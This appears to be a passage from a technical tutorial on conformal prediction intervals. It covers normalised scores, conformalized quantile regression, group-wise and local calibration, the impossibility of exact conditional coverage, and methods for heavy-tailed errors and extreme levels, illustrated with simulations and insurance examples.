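Coverage can still differ between inputs if the shape of the noise changes with the input. Suppose half the inputs have normal noise, the other half have the Student-t noise of version B, and the model's $\sigma(x)$ is exactly right. At the 90% level, the threshold is about 1.54, and coverage is 87.6% in the normal half and 92.4% in the heavy-tailed half. At the 99% level, the threshold is about 2.86, and the normal half has the higher coverage, 99.6% compared with 98.4%.

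### When the predicted noise level is wrong

Estimating a noise level is harder than estimating a mean. The usual method fits a second regression model to the absolute residuals of the first, using the same training data for both. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* points out that these residuals are smaller than the errors on new data, because the first model was fitted to minimise them. A large network may have almost no training error, which leaves the second model little to learn from. Calibration corrects the average width but cannot recover which inputs are noisy. If the noise level is constant, estimating it only adds error and makes the intervals wider than they would be with the plain score.

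Small values of $\hat\sigma(x)$ also cause problems, because dividing by them produces very large scores. Practitioners often add a constant $\gamma$ to $\hat\sigma(x)$ to prevent this. The experiments in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* rescale the response by its mean absolute value and set $\gamma=1$, which worked considerably better than $\gamma=0$. But the constant also makes the interval widths more equal across inputs. In version A with the true noise level and $\gamma=1$, the intervals become $\pm 0.895\,(0.5x+1)$. They cover 99% of responses at $x=1$ and 79% at $x=5$. Their average width is 4.03, slightly below the ideal 4.11, so a comparison based on marginal coverage and average width would favour them over the ideal intervals.

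Dewolf and colleagues tested how a badly estimated noise level affects coverage, using simulated data in which the standard deviation was a tenth of the mean. They sorted test points into three equal groups by estimated variance and measured coverage in each, at a 90% target. The estimate was either the true variance $\sigma^2$ or $5(\sigma^2-0.5)^2+0.5$. The second formula imitates a fault they had seen in trained models, which often estimated as much variance in low-noise regions as in high-noise ones.

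| Estimate of the variance | Score | Low group | Medium group | High group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Absolute residual | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| True | Normalised | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Wrong | Absolute residual | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Wrong | Normalised | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

When test points are grouped by the wrong noise estimate, constant-width intervals appear to have the right coverage in every group. Their coverage at a given input is the same as before, but the groups now contain different points. The group with the lowest estimated noise holds the medium-noise points, and each of the other two is half quiet points and half noisy ones, so the 95% coverage on quiet points and the 86% coverage on noisy points average out. Grouping test points by a model's own noise estimate can therefore hide the uneven coverage that the grouping is meant to detect.

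An error in the estimated mean can also make coverage uneven, even if the noise level is constant. In one example, *Conformal Prediction Assessment* fits a straight line to a sine curve. A constant-width interval then covers too much where the line is close to the curve and too little where it is far away. The gap remains however much data we collect.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Quantile regression, which minimises the pinball loss, doesn't need a separate estimate of the noise level. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* corrects its output with held-out data. The method, CQR for short, starts from estimates $\hat q_{lo}(x)$ and $\hat q_{hi}(x)$ of the 5% and 95% quantiles, fitted on the training part. The score of a calibration point is

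$$E=\max\{\hat q_{lo}(x)-y,\;\; y-\hat q_{hi}(x)\}.$$

A response outside the interval has a positive score, equal to its distance from the nearer end. A response inside has a negative score, equal in size to that distance. If $Q$ is the usual conformal threshold of these scores, the new interval is

$$[\hat q_{lo}(x)-Q,\;\; \hat q_{hi}(x)+Q].$$

$Q$ is positive when the original intervals miss too often, which widens them, and negative when they cover too much, which shrinks them. The coverage proof is the same as for any other score.

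CQR adds the same amount to the interval at every input, so coverage can vary with the input if the fitted quantiles are wrong by a constant factor. If the quantile model in version A gives $\pm 0.7x$ instead of $\pm 0.82x$, CQR adds about 0.21 on each side, and the intervals cover 93% at $x=1$ and 86% at $x=5$. Treating $0.7x$ as a noise level and normalising would multiply it by 1.175 and give 90% everywhere. In simulations by Dewolf and colleagues, multiplying the standard deviation by 5 left the conditional coverage of normalised scores unchanged but worsened it for intervals corrected by addition. If the fitted interval were instead too narrow by the same distance at every input, CQR would correct it exactly and normalising would not.

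The experiments in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* cover 11 datasets with 20 random splits each, at a 90% target. The average interval lengths, in units of the mean absolute response, were:

| Base model | Constant width | Normalised | CQR | Quantile regression without calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 2.23 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.49 |

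All the calibrated methods covered about 90%. The uncalibrated forest covered 92.6% and the uncalibrated network 88.5%, although both also trained on the calibration points. CQR was better than the constant-width and normalised methods on ten of the eleven datasets.

The setup of the comparison slightly favours CQR, because the quantile forest had its nominal quantile levels tuned by cross-validation to shorten the intervals, while the normalised methods used $\gamma=1$ throughout. The paper reports only length and marginal coverage, so some of the shortening could come from undercovering the noisiest inputs, as in the example with $\gamma=1$ above.

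CQR can also calibrate the two ends separately, so that each side has its own guaranteed miss rate. This is useful when an error in one direction is worse than in the other, as when underestimating a flood is worse than overestimating it. Separate calibration increased the average interval length for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* proves that, under additional assumptions, the interval lengths of CQR and a rival variant published in the same year both approach the best possible length in large samples. In finite samples, CQR's intervals were typically shorter.

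### Calibrating within groups

Both methods so far use one threshold for all inputs and rely on a model to estimate where the noise is larger. Mondrian conformal prediction instead divides the calibration set into groups by a rule fixed in advance and runs split conformal prediction separately in each, so each group gets its own threshold. The coverage guarantee then holds within every group, even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the data within each group are exchangeable.

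In version A, suppose we divide the inputs at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and use absolute residuals. For $x$ between 4 and 5, the half-width tends to 3.71, so coverage falls from 94% at $x=4$ to 86% at $x=5$, compared with 78% and 67% for the single constant width. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the half-width tends to 0.49, which gives only 67% coverage at $x=1$, because the noise in this group rises from zero to its maximum, just as it does over the whole range. Using normalised scores within groups would remove most of the variation in coverage.

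Using groups also leaves fewer calibration points for setting each threshold. With 99 points and five equal groups, each group has about 20. A group's actual coverage then has a standard deviation of about six percentage points from one calibration set to the next, compared with three for a single threshold set from all 99 points. A 99% interval needs at least 99 points in every group.

Dewolf and colleagues compared group-wise and single thresholds on six real datasets with 372 to 9,568 rows, using four models that estimate a noise level and three groups based on the estimated variance. Coverage in each group stayed centred on 90% with group-wise calibration. With a single threshold, it was often far above or below 90%, and the same model could cover too much on one dataset and too little on another. The theorem guarantees the group-wise result, so the informative finding is how badly the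 single thresholds did. Nobody can check whether the groups separate low-noise inputs from high-noise ones, because that would take repeated measurements at the same input. Dewolf and colleagues suggest that users with little data first plot the distribution of calibration scores in each group. If the curves coincide, one threshold is probably enough.

### Calibrating near one input

Group boundaries can separate similar inputs. For example, a patient aged 35 may have more in common with one aged 36 than with one aged 26. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a smoother method. For a chosen input $x_0$, each calibration score gets a weight that falls with the distance between its input and $x_0$, and the threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores. In version A, giving equal weight to all points between 3.5 and 4.5 and none to the rest produces a half-width near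 3.30, compared with the ideal of 3.29 at $x=4$. The two are this close because the noise is smaller below 4 by as much as it is larger above 4.

The guarantee applies to an input drawn at random from the neighbourhood of $x_0$, not to $x_0$ itself. A narrower neighbourhood keeps that input closer to $x_0$ but gives weight to fewer calibration points. The guarantee is also specific to the chosen centre, so we must recompute the whole set of intervals for every new $x_0$.

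### Why exact conditional coverage is out of reach

For continuous inputs, the impossibility result that Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 rules out shrinking the neighbourhood until the guarantee holds at single inputs.

Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input for every distribution, and we give it 1,000 points from version A. Take any input, say $x=3$, and any extreme response, say a million. Consider a second distribution that matches version A except in a tiny window around 3, which contains one input in a million and where the response is always a million. The guarantee also covers this distribution, so for inputs in the window the interval must contain a million at least 90% of the time.

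The chance that any of the 1,000 data points lands in the window is at most $1{,}000\times 10^{-6}=0.1\%$, so the data can almost never be used to tell which distribution they came from. The method therefore behaves almost identically on data from version A, and its interval at inputs near 3 must contain a million at least 89.9% of the time. Shrinking the window brings this bound as close to 90% as we like. The same argument applies to every other response value.

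Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result as follows. If a method has distribution-free conditional coverage, and no single input value has positive probability, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

The expected length of the interval is the integral of this probability over all $y$, which is infinite. One method that achieves 90% conditional coverage outputs the whole number line with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, without using the data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves the same impossibility by rewriting conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a larger class of distributions, then applying a 1950s theorem on hypothesis tests.

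The normalised scores are consistent with the theorem because they achieve exact conditional coverage only when the scaled noise has the same distribution at every input, which is not true of the distribution with the window. The theorem does not apply to inputs that take only a few separate values, such as which of three hospitals took the reading, because each value has positive probability and its own calibration points.

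Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, coverage within every subgroup containing at least a share $\delta$ of the population. It still requires much wider intervals for everyone. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in every subgroup containing at least a tenth of the population takes 99% intervals, because the miss rate in such a subgroup is then at most 10% even if all the misses fall in it. In version A, this widens the intervals by 57%, from $\pm 1.645\,\sigma(x)$ to $\pm 2.58\,\sigma(x)$.

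Useful guarantees become possible again when the list of subgroups is limited. Barber and colleagues give a method for a list whose members may overlap. For a new input, it computes a threshold within each listed subgroup that contains the input and has enough calibration points, then uses the largest threshold. The interval's width depends on the complexity of the list, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of points that the listed sets can split in every possible way). The VC dimension of all circles in a two-dimensional input space is 3. The method comes close to the best interval of its kind when the VC dimension is much smaller than $\delta n/\log^2 n$. With $\delta=0.1$, that expression is about 2 for 1,000 calibration points and about 75 for 100,000, so even covering every circular neighbourhood may need a lot of data. Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute the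 largest threshold efficiently.

### Coverage over a family of shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to choose how much conditional coverage to ask for. Coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every input if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=0$$

for every function $f$ of the input. Each $f$ is a way of weighting inputs. If $f=1$, the equation is ordinary marginal coverage. If $f$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is coverage within that group. A non-negative $f$ also describes a shift, meaning a future population in which inputs with large $f$ are more common. Gibbs and colleagues ask for the equation to hold only for $f$ in a chosen family $\mathcal F$.

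If $f(x)=x$ in version A, it describes a future population where large inputs are proportionally more common. The constant-width intervals cover 90% of the original population but would cover only 84% of this one.

The method replaces the single threshold by a function $g(x)$ from the family, fitted to the calibration scores by quantile regression. To decide whether a candidate response $y$ belongs in the interval for a new input, we:

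1. compute the score that the new point would have if its response were $y$;
2. add this point to the calibration set and fit $g$ to all $n+1$ scores;
3. keep $y$ if its score is at most $g$ at the new input.

If the family contains only constants, this method is split conformal prediction. Implemented directly, it would require refitting for every possible $y$, but Gibbs and colleagues give an efficient algorithm.

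The guarantee follows from the condition for a minimum of the pinball loss. At the best $g$, nudging it in the direction of any $f$ in the family must not lower the loss. Apart from points that lie exactly on the fitted curve, this gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(X_i)\big(\mathbf 1\{S_i\le g(X_i)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)=0,$$

where $S_i$ is the score of point $i$. The fit treats the new point like all the others, so by exchangeability the equation holds for the new point on average, which is the coverage condition. Points on the curve can only push coverage up. For a list of groups, coverage in group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and, for continuous scores, at most

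$$1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X\in G)}.$$

With 999 calibration points and the five equal groups of version A, coverage in each group is between 90% and 92.5%. A randomised version gives exactly 90% coverage in each group.

In Version A, this can work better than groups. If the family contains all functions $a+bx$ and the scores are absolute residuals, the true 90% quantile of the scores, $0.82x$, belongs to the family, so the fitted threshold approaches the ideal half-width at every input without any model of the noise level. If the noise level were a curved function of $x$, the threshold would approach only the best linear approximation, but coverage would still be right under every shift of the form $a+bx$.

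If the fit leaves out the new point, quantile regression on the calibration scores undercovers noticeably when the family has one dimension for every 10 or 20 calibration points. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, their method, which includes the new point, kept coverage near 90% at those ratios.

Once the family has as many dimensions as there are points, $g$ can pass through every score, so every candidate $y$ is accepted and the interval is the whole line. For very flexible families, Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on how much $g$ varies. The penalty reduces coverage somewhat, but the method can estimate by how much for each shift. For example, a user might learn that coverage around one kind of input is about 86% instead of 90%. In a simulation with a family of smooth bumps, the estimates matched the observed coverage.

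Sometimes the group that matters depends on the response, as when an insurer wants coverage among policies that end up with a claim, which nobody can identify in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups and shifts defined by inputs and responses together. With $d$ groups, its bound on the coverage error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 calibration points roughly halves it.

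### Widths that also follow the model's ignorance

A model's errors also grow where it has seen few training points, even if the noise there is no larger. A quantile model has little to go on in such places, and the calibration set has few points there too. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, therefore add up two widths:

$$\hat f(x)\pm\big(\gamma_1\,a(x)+\gamma_2\,e(x)\big).$$

Here $a(x)$ estimates the noise by quantile regression on the residuals, and $e(x)$ measures how much the prediction varies across 100 refits of the model on resampled training data. The method computes both separately above and below the prediction. For each ratio $\lambda=\gamma_2/\gamma_1$ on a grid from 0 to 100, it finds the smallest $\gamma_1$ whose intervals cover enough held-out points. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss.

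In a simulation with constant noise and inputs concentrated around zero, quantile regression on the residuals undercovered where data were sparse. Intervals from the refitted models alone were a little too narrow where data were plentiful and too wide far from the data. Coverage of the combined intervals stayed near the 90% target throughout.

On 17 real datasets with a 95% target, ordinary conformalized quantile regression gave intervals that were 28.3% wider than CLEAR's on average, and the refitted models alone gave intervals 17.5% wider. When the quantile regression was fitted to residuals instead of raw responses, its intervals were only 3% wider than CLEAR's. Most of the improvement over ordinary quantile regression therefore came from using residuals, and a user who wants a simple method could use that version. Azizi and colleagues explain that a poorly fitted quantile model distorts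 the estimated noise when it is trained on raw responses, but at worst gives a constant width when it is trained on residuals. The difference in pinball loss between the residual version and CLEAR was larger, at 9.4%, so adding the second width improved the placement of the intervals more than their average width.

As expected, the chosen ratio $\lambda$ was larger with more features and less training data. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, with only two input features, $\lambda$ was 0.64 and the refitting term was about 3% of the noise term. With all the features and a fifth of the training data, $\lambda$ was 100 and the refitting term was about 250 times the noise term. The grid stopped at $\lambda = 100$, so the best ratio may have been higher still. The large ratio more likely reflects a poor noise estimate, which the method gave little weight, than house prices with almost no noise.

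In their main experiments, Azizi and colleagues used the same held-out data to choose $\lambda$ and to set the width, which breaks the conformal guarantee. They also ran a version that splits the data between the two steps. All their calibration sets had at least 150 points, and they warn that two parameters could overfit smaller sets.

### How close the methods come with little data

Interval widths on real data do not show whether coverage is even. In *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, Chen and Li (2026) measured how even coverage was on eight datasets with 11,934 to 68,784 rows. They deliberately used few labels, with 2% of the rows for training the main model and 1% for calibration, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

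One of their methods, rectified conformal prediction, resembles that of Gibbs and colleagues but is simpler. It learns a threshold function $q(x)$ from half the calibration scores and subtracts $q(X)$ from each score $S$ in the other half. It then adds the ordinary conformal threshold of these differences to $q(x)$. Adding a constant to the learned $q$ would not change the final threshold, because the conformal threshold of the differences would fall by the same amount.

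The table gives the percent coverage (ideally 90) in the worst-covered slice of the input space. Chen and Li chose the slice using one sample and measured its coverage on another.

| Dataset | Constant threshold | CQR | Rectified | CQR with synthetic labels | Rectified with synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 84.3 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| Diamond prices | 62.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
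| Gas turbine | 71.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 | 83.9 |
| Ship propulsion | 75.2 | 81.7 | 76.0 | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| Graphics-chip speed | 73.9 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Superconductors | 79.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Video transcoding | 74.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Wave-energy farms | 78.1 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 |

Every method had marginal coverage between 88% and 92%, but with a constant threshold, coverage on the worst slice of the diamond data was only 62%. CQR and rectified prediction both raised worst-slice coverage on all eight datasets, but neither reached 90% on any of them. On the ship data, rectified prediction raised it by less than a percentage point. The calibration set there had about 119 examples, which leaves about 60 for learning how the threshold varies with 16 inputs.

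The last two columns add synthetic labels. A separate model predicts responses for a large pool of unlabelled rows, which then help to train the quantile functions. Its predictions may be biased, so the training loss has a correction:

$$\text{loss on true labels} + \lambda\,(\text{loss on the synthetic pool} - \text{loss on synthetic labels for the true-label rows}).$$

The weight on the synthetic labels is $\lambda$, which Chen and Li set to 1. The bracketed term averages to zero even if the model's labels are biased, because the same model labels both sets of rows. The final threshold uses only true labels that were not used in training, so the marginal guarantee still holds. The synthetic labels improved worst-slice coverage on all eight datasets for rectified prediction and on seven for CQR, and they made the prediction sets smaller on average.

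These gains depend on a labelling model that someone else has already trained. Chen and Li trained theirs on 16% of the rows, eight times as many as the main model had. The gains are also largest when true labels are scarcest. On the diamond data, rectified prediction had an average squared gap of 0.0071 between coverage and target over 30 groups of inputs. In a smaller experiment with ten splits, synthetic labels lowered this kind of gap by 0.0067 with half as many true labels as in the main experiment, by 0.0043 with the same number, and by 0.0010 with twice as many.

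## Setting intervals when large errors are common

The conformal guarantee still holds when errors have heavy tails because it depends only on the ranks of the scores. For example, we could turn normal errors into Student-t errors by stretching them with an increasing function. The ranks would not change, so coverage would stay the same, but the threshold would grow with the scores and make the intervals wider.

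The table gives the half-widths for errors with variance 1, along with the smallest calibration set that allows a finite interval.

| Level | Normal | Student-t, $\nu=3$ | Ratio | Calibration points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±1.64 | ±1.36 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 99% | ±2.58 | ±3.37 | 1.31 | 99 |
| 99.9% | ±3.29 | ±7.46 | 2.27 | 999 |

Far into the tail, each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ multiplies the Student-t half-width by about $10^{1/3}\approx 2.15$. At 99.99% coverage, the half-width is 16.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.89 for the normal. In version B of the running example, which has this Student-t noise, the 99.9% interval at $x=4$ is $14\pm14.9$, which includes negative responses.

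### How many calibration points a level needs

The conformal threshold, the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, is finite only if $k\le n$. For any level this means

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

*On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (Hong and Nasreddine, 2026) proves the same limit for full conformal prediction, which adds each candidate response to the data instead of holding out a calibration set. Below the limit, the prediction region is the whole real line.

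A calibration set of exactly the minimum size makes the threshold equal to the largest score, which is very unstable under heavy tails. Let $j=n-k+1$ be the number of scores at or above the threshold's rank. The threshold exceeds a large value $t$ only if at least $j$ scores do, so for errors with $\nu$ degrees of freedom

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{threshold}>t)\approx\binom{n}{j}\,\mathbb{P}(S>t)^{j}\;\propto\; t^{-\nu j}.$$

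The average threshold is the integral of this probability over $t$, and it is finite only when $\nu j>1$. The same condition appears in a theorem in *A new class of tests for convex-ordered families* (Lando and Benjrada, 2025) on estimating the mean of a ranked observation when the distribution itself has no finite mean. If the scores have a finite mean, so does every ranked score. *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables* (2018) starts from this standard fact.

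The heaviest tail that Pernot fitted to real errors had $\nu=0.8$. At the 99% level, 99 calibration points give $j=1$ and $\nu j=0.8$, so the average threshold is infinite. With 199 points, $j=2$ and $\nu j=1.6$, so the average is finite. Each interval is finite in both cases, but in a simulation study with 99 points the mean width may not converge, however many repetitions are run. Such a study should report the median width instead.

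In version B the average width is always finite, but a small calibration set still makes the intervals much wider. With Student-t noise and 99 calibration points, the threshold for a 99% interval averages $4.6\sigma(x)$, while the exact value is $3.37\sigma(x)$. Its standard deviation across calibration sets is about $3\sigma(x)$. With normal noise, the average would be $2.74\sigma(x)$ and the standard deviation $0.4\sigma(x)$. With 999 points, the Student-t threshold averages $3.46\sigma(x)$, with a standard deviation of $0.4\sigma(x)$. Average coverage is exactly 99% for both set sizes and both kinds of noise.

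### Insurance claims at the 99.5% level

Solvency II, the European insurance regulation, uses a 99.5% level, which requires at least 199 calibration points. *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (Hong, 2025) tested upper bounds at this level on samples of 200 simulated claims. Each claim was a recorded input plus a tiny error. The input had a Pareto-type distribution with $\mathbb{P}(X>t)=(1+t/10)^{-3}$, so its tail index is $1/3$, as in version B.

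Hong's method does not fit a model. It adjusts each past claim by the difference between the new customer's inputs and the old customer's, divided by $n$, and takes the $k$-th smallest adjusted claim as the upper bound. With 200 past claims and a target coverage of 99.5%, the bound is the largest adjusted claim. Over 2,000 repetitions, the bounds covered 99.6% of new claims, compared with 98.8% for a random forest and 57.8% for a gamma regression, a standard actuarial model.

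The gamma regression's median bound was 3.28, although the average claim was 5. A fixed bound of 3.28 would cover about 57% of claims, which suggests that the fitted bounds barely varied with the input. This failure probably came more from the fit than from the shape of the gamma distribution.

The example also differs from the heavy-tailed noise discussed so far because the heavy tail is in the input. A forecaster who used the input fully would need only a very short interval just above its value. Hong's benchmark, the 99.5% quantile of all claims, ignores the input, and the conformal bound nearly does too, since it gives the input a weight of $1/200$. The benchmark works out to 48.5, while the largest of 200 such claims averages about 69, or 1.4 times as much. Hong reports a ratio of only 1.13, but estimated the benchmark from simulated claims, and such an estimate is noisy when the tail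 is this heavy.

Hong then applied the method to 22,036 settled personal-injury claims, with a median of 13,845 dollars and a maximum of about 4.5 million. The upper bounds were 85,333 dollars at 90%, 148,993 at 95% and 544,093 at 99.5%. Going from 95% to 99.5% cuts the misses tenfold and multiplies the bound by 3.65. If the tail follows a power law there, the tail index is about 0.56 and the variance is infinite. The inputs again have almost no influence. Their weight is $1/22{,}036$, so they move the bound by a few cents, and a fatal injury gets practically the same bound as a minor one.

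Hong suggests that the insurer could set its risk capital for this line of business at 544,093 dollars. But that figure bounds a single claim, and an insurer that pays hundreds of claims a year has to cover their sum. Hong's formula also caps the rank at $n$, so it returns a finite bound even when there are too few claims for 99.5% coverage. With 100 claims, the bound's coverage would be $100/101$, or 99.0%.

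### Dividing the misses between the two tails

A symmetric interval makes little sense for claims, which cannot be negative but can be very large. For the Pareto-type distribution above, a 99% interval that leaves out 0.5% on each side runs from 0.02 to 48.5. An interval that leaves out the whole 1% at the top has the same coverage but runs from 0 to 36.4. The equal-tailed interval is 33% longer.

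Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, works out how the length depends on this division as $\alpha$ shrinks. Let $c$ be the share of $\alpha$ that goes to the upper end, so that a share $c\alpha$ of responses may fall above the interval and $(1-c)\alpha$ below it. When both tails follow power laws with tail index $\xi$, the length, divided by the upper $1-\alpha$ quantile, tends to

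$$g(c)=c^{-\xi}+\gamma\,(1-c)^{-\xi}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the size of the lower tail relative to the upper. It is the limit of the lower quantile's distance from zero divided by the upper quantile's, as their shared tail probability goes to zero. The powers arise because the value exceeded by a share $s$ of responses is proportional to $s^{-\xi}$, so replacing $\alpha$ by $c\alpha$ multiplies the endpoint by $c^{-\xi}$.

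To find the best division, we set the derivative to zero:

$$-\xi c^{-\xi-1}+\gamma\xi(1-c)^{-\xi-1}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1-c}{c}=\gamma^{1/(1+\xi)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c^*=\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{1/(1+\xi)}}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, as in version B, the best choice is $c=1/2$. When the upper tail dominates, $\gamma=0$ and $c^*=1$. The shortest length is 1, while equal tails give $2^{\xi}$, which is 1.26 for $\xi=1/3$, or 26% longer. The 33% in the example above falls towards 26% as the level rises.

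Between these extremes, equal tails lengthen the interval only slightly unless one tail is much larger than the other. For $\xi=1/3$, an equal-tailed interval is 1.4% longer than one with the best division if the lower tail is half the size of the upper one, and 11% longer if it is a tenth of the size. Assigning almost none of the miscoverage to a heavy tail lengthens the interval far more. In one of Wang's simulations, both tails had $\xi=1$ and the lower was twice as large. At the 99% level with 50,000 calibration points, the median length in the units above was 6.23 for equal tails, 6.02 for a division chosen from the data, and 2,840 when the lower end got the smallest possible share.

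Wang's rule for choosing $c$ does not require estimating $\xi$ or $\gamma$. It fits quantiles on one part of the data, computes the average interval width on a second part for each $c$ in a grid, and keeps the $c$ with the smallest average. It then calibrates the two ends of the interval separately on a third part. The coverage guarantee still holds because the calibration data are not used to choose $c$. A finite threshold at each end requires at least $2/\alpha-1$ calibration points, or 199 for a 99% interval.

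Wang tested the rule on two real datasets with a 95% target and 20 random splits. For the total claim cost of each of 24,944 French motor policies, its intervals were 0.605 times as long as equal-tailed ones. For the sizes of 72,685 American wildfires they were 0.416 times as long, partly because the equal-tailed intervals covered 97.7% and were longer than necessary. On both datasets the rule allocated nearly all the allowed misses to values above the interval. On the motor policies, 4.9% of the totals fell above their intervals, compared with 2.5% for equal tails. The rule therefore shortened the intervals by missing about twice as many expensive policies, which an insurer concerned mainly with those policies would not consider an improvement.

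The formula applies to power-law tails. With log-normal noise, the relative penalty for equal tails shrinks to zero as coverage approaches 100%, but very slowly. For a standard log-normal, the 99.9% equal-tailed interval is still 22% longer than the one with all misses at the top. Using a single division of the misses between the tails also fails when some inputs have a dominant upper tail and others a dominant lower one. Whatever value of $c$ we choose, the intervals in one of the groups will be at least $2^\xi$ times as long as necessary in the limit, and equal tails are the best compromise.

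### Is there a shortest interval?

Hong and Nasreddine prove that no distribution-free prediction interval has the shortest mean length. Suppose some valid method achieved the smallest possible mean length $d$, whatever the distribution. The interval between two suitably ranked observations is also valid, and its mean length is at most

$$\frac{2(n-1)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2n-1}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the responses. For a distribution with a small enough $\sigma$, this is less than $d$, which is a contradiction.

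The theorem shows only that no positive minimum length holds for all distributions at once. This is unsurprising, because recording claims in thousands of dollars divides every length by a thousand. A given distribution can still have a shortest length. Wang proves that when the upper tail dominates and the density decreases far out, no valid prediction set can be shorter on average than about the upper $1-\alpha$ quantile. The data-driven division reaches this limit as $\alpha$ shrinks, provided that extreme calibration sets do not dominate the average length.

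### Separate guarantees for each tail

Often one kind of miss matters more than the other. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, let the user fix a miss rate $\alpha^-$ for the lower end and $\alpha^+$ for the upper end. Conformalized quantile regression already allowed this for fitted quantiles, and their version also covers plain and normalised residuals. The method ranks the signed errors $y-m(x)$ to set the upper end and the errors $m(x)-y$ to set the lower end, each with its own threshold. By the usual rank argument,

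$$\mathbb{P}(Y>\text{upper end})\le\alpha^+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}(Y<\text{lower end})\le\alpha^-,$$

and total coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha^--\alpha^+$.

Cuonzo and Deliu's upper bound on total coverage is loose. For a 90% interval with 5% on each side, it allows coverage of just over 95% however large the calibration set is, and they link this gap to the slightly wider intervals in their experiments. But as long as the lower end stays below the upper end, no response can miss on both sides, so the two miss rates add up and, without ties, total coverage is at most $2/(n+1)$ above 90%.

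In a simulation with left-skewed Student-t noise and 5 degrees of freedom, 9.5% of responses fell below ordinary 90% intervals of the form $m(x)\pm q$, and almost none fell above them. When the two ends were calibrated separately, 4.8% fell below and 4.1% above, but the average width rose 15%, from 2.29 to 2.63. The intervals are wider because separate calibration moves misses out of the heavy tail, whereas Wang's rule moves misses into it to make intervals shorter.

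Cuonzo and Deliu also found that scores should keep their sign. If every negative score is replaced with zero, calibration can move an endpoint outwards but never inwards. On the skewed data, this replacement gave an upper endpoint that no response exceeded and an average width of 3.36, compared with 2.74 when the same quantile scores kept their sign. Wang's procedure also never moves an endpoint inwards, so it cannot shorten intervals that start out too wide.

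For investors, the lower bound matters most. On three exchange-traded funds, returns fell below the intervals from both a standard volatility model and the ordinary two-sided conformal method more often than the 10% target. Calibrating the lower and upper bounds separately came closest to the target. Because returns are not exchangeable, Cuonzo and Deliu adjusted the miss rates over time, which gives a long-run guarantee instead of a finite-sample one.

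### Beyond the largest calibration score

Some users need levels that their calibration set cannot support. A dam operator with ten years of daily river flows has about 3,650 observations, too few for a 99.99% bound, which takes at least 9,999. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, extrapolate past the largest score with a generalised Pareto distribution. Above a high threshold $u$, the model for the scores is

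$$\mathbb{P}(S>s)\approx p_u\left(1+\xi\,\frac{s-u}{a}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $p_u$ is the share of scores above $u$, $a$ is a scale and $\xi$ is the tail index. We fit $a$ and $\xi$ to the scores above $u$. The score that a share $p$ of future scores should exceed is then

$$s_p=u+\frac{a}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

For the absolute z-scores of version B, the 95% quantile is $u=1.84$, and the tail just above it has a scale of about $a=0.75$. With $\xi=1/3$ and $p=0.0001$, the formula gives 17.5, close to the true value of 16.2. With the same scale, $\xi=0.2$ gives 11.1 and $\xi=0.5$ gives 33.9. Such errors in $\xi$ are common because with 1,000 calibration points only 50 scores lie above $u$, and an estimate of $\xi$ from 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.19.

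Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the extreme quantile instead of the estimate. Suppose the interval contains the true $1-\alpha_1$ quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$. A new score is independent of the calibration data and falls below that quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha_1$, so it falls below the upper end with probability at least $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$. Choosing $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=\alpha/2$ makes this product at least $1-\alpha$.

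The argument assumes that the confidence interval has its stated coverage, which requires the tail above $u$ to be close to a generalised Pareto. For most common distributions this is true in the limit of large $u$, but no finite sample can confirm it. If one claim in 20,000 hits a policy limit of a hundred million, a calibration set of 1,000 claims will probably contain none of them, and the fitted tail may end far below that limit. The method does not have the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and Pasche and colleagues point out that no method that extrapolates past the data can have it.

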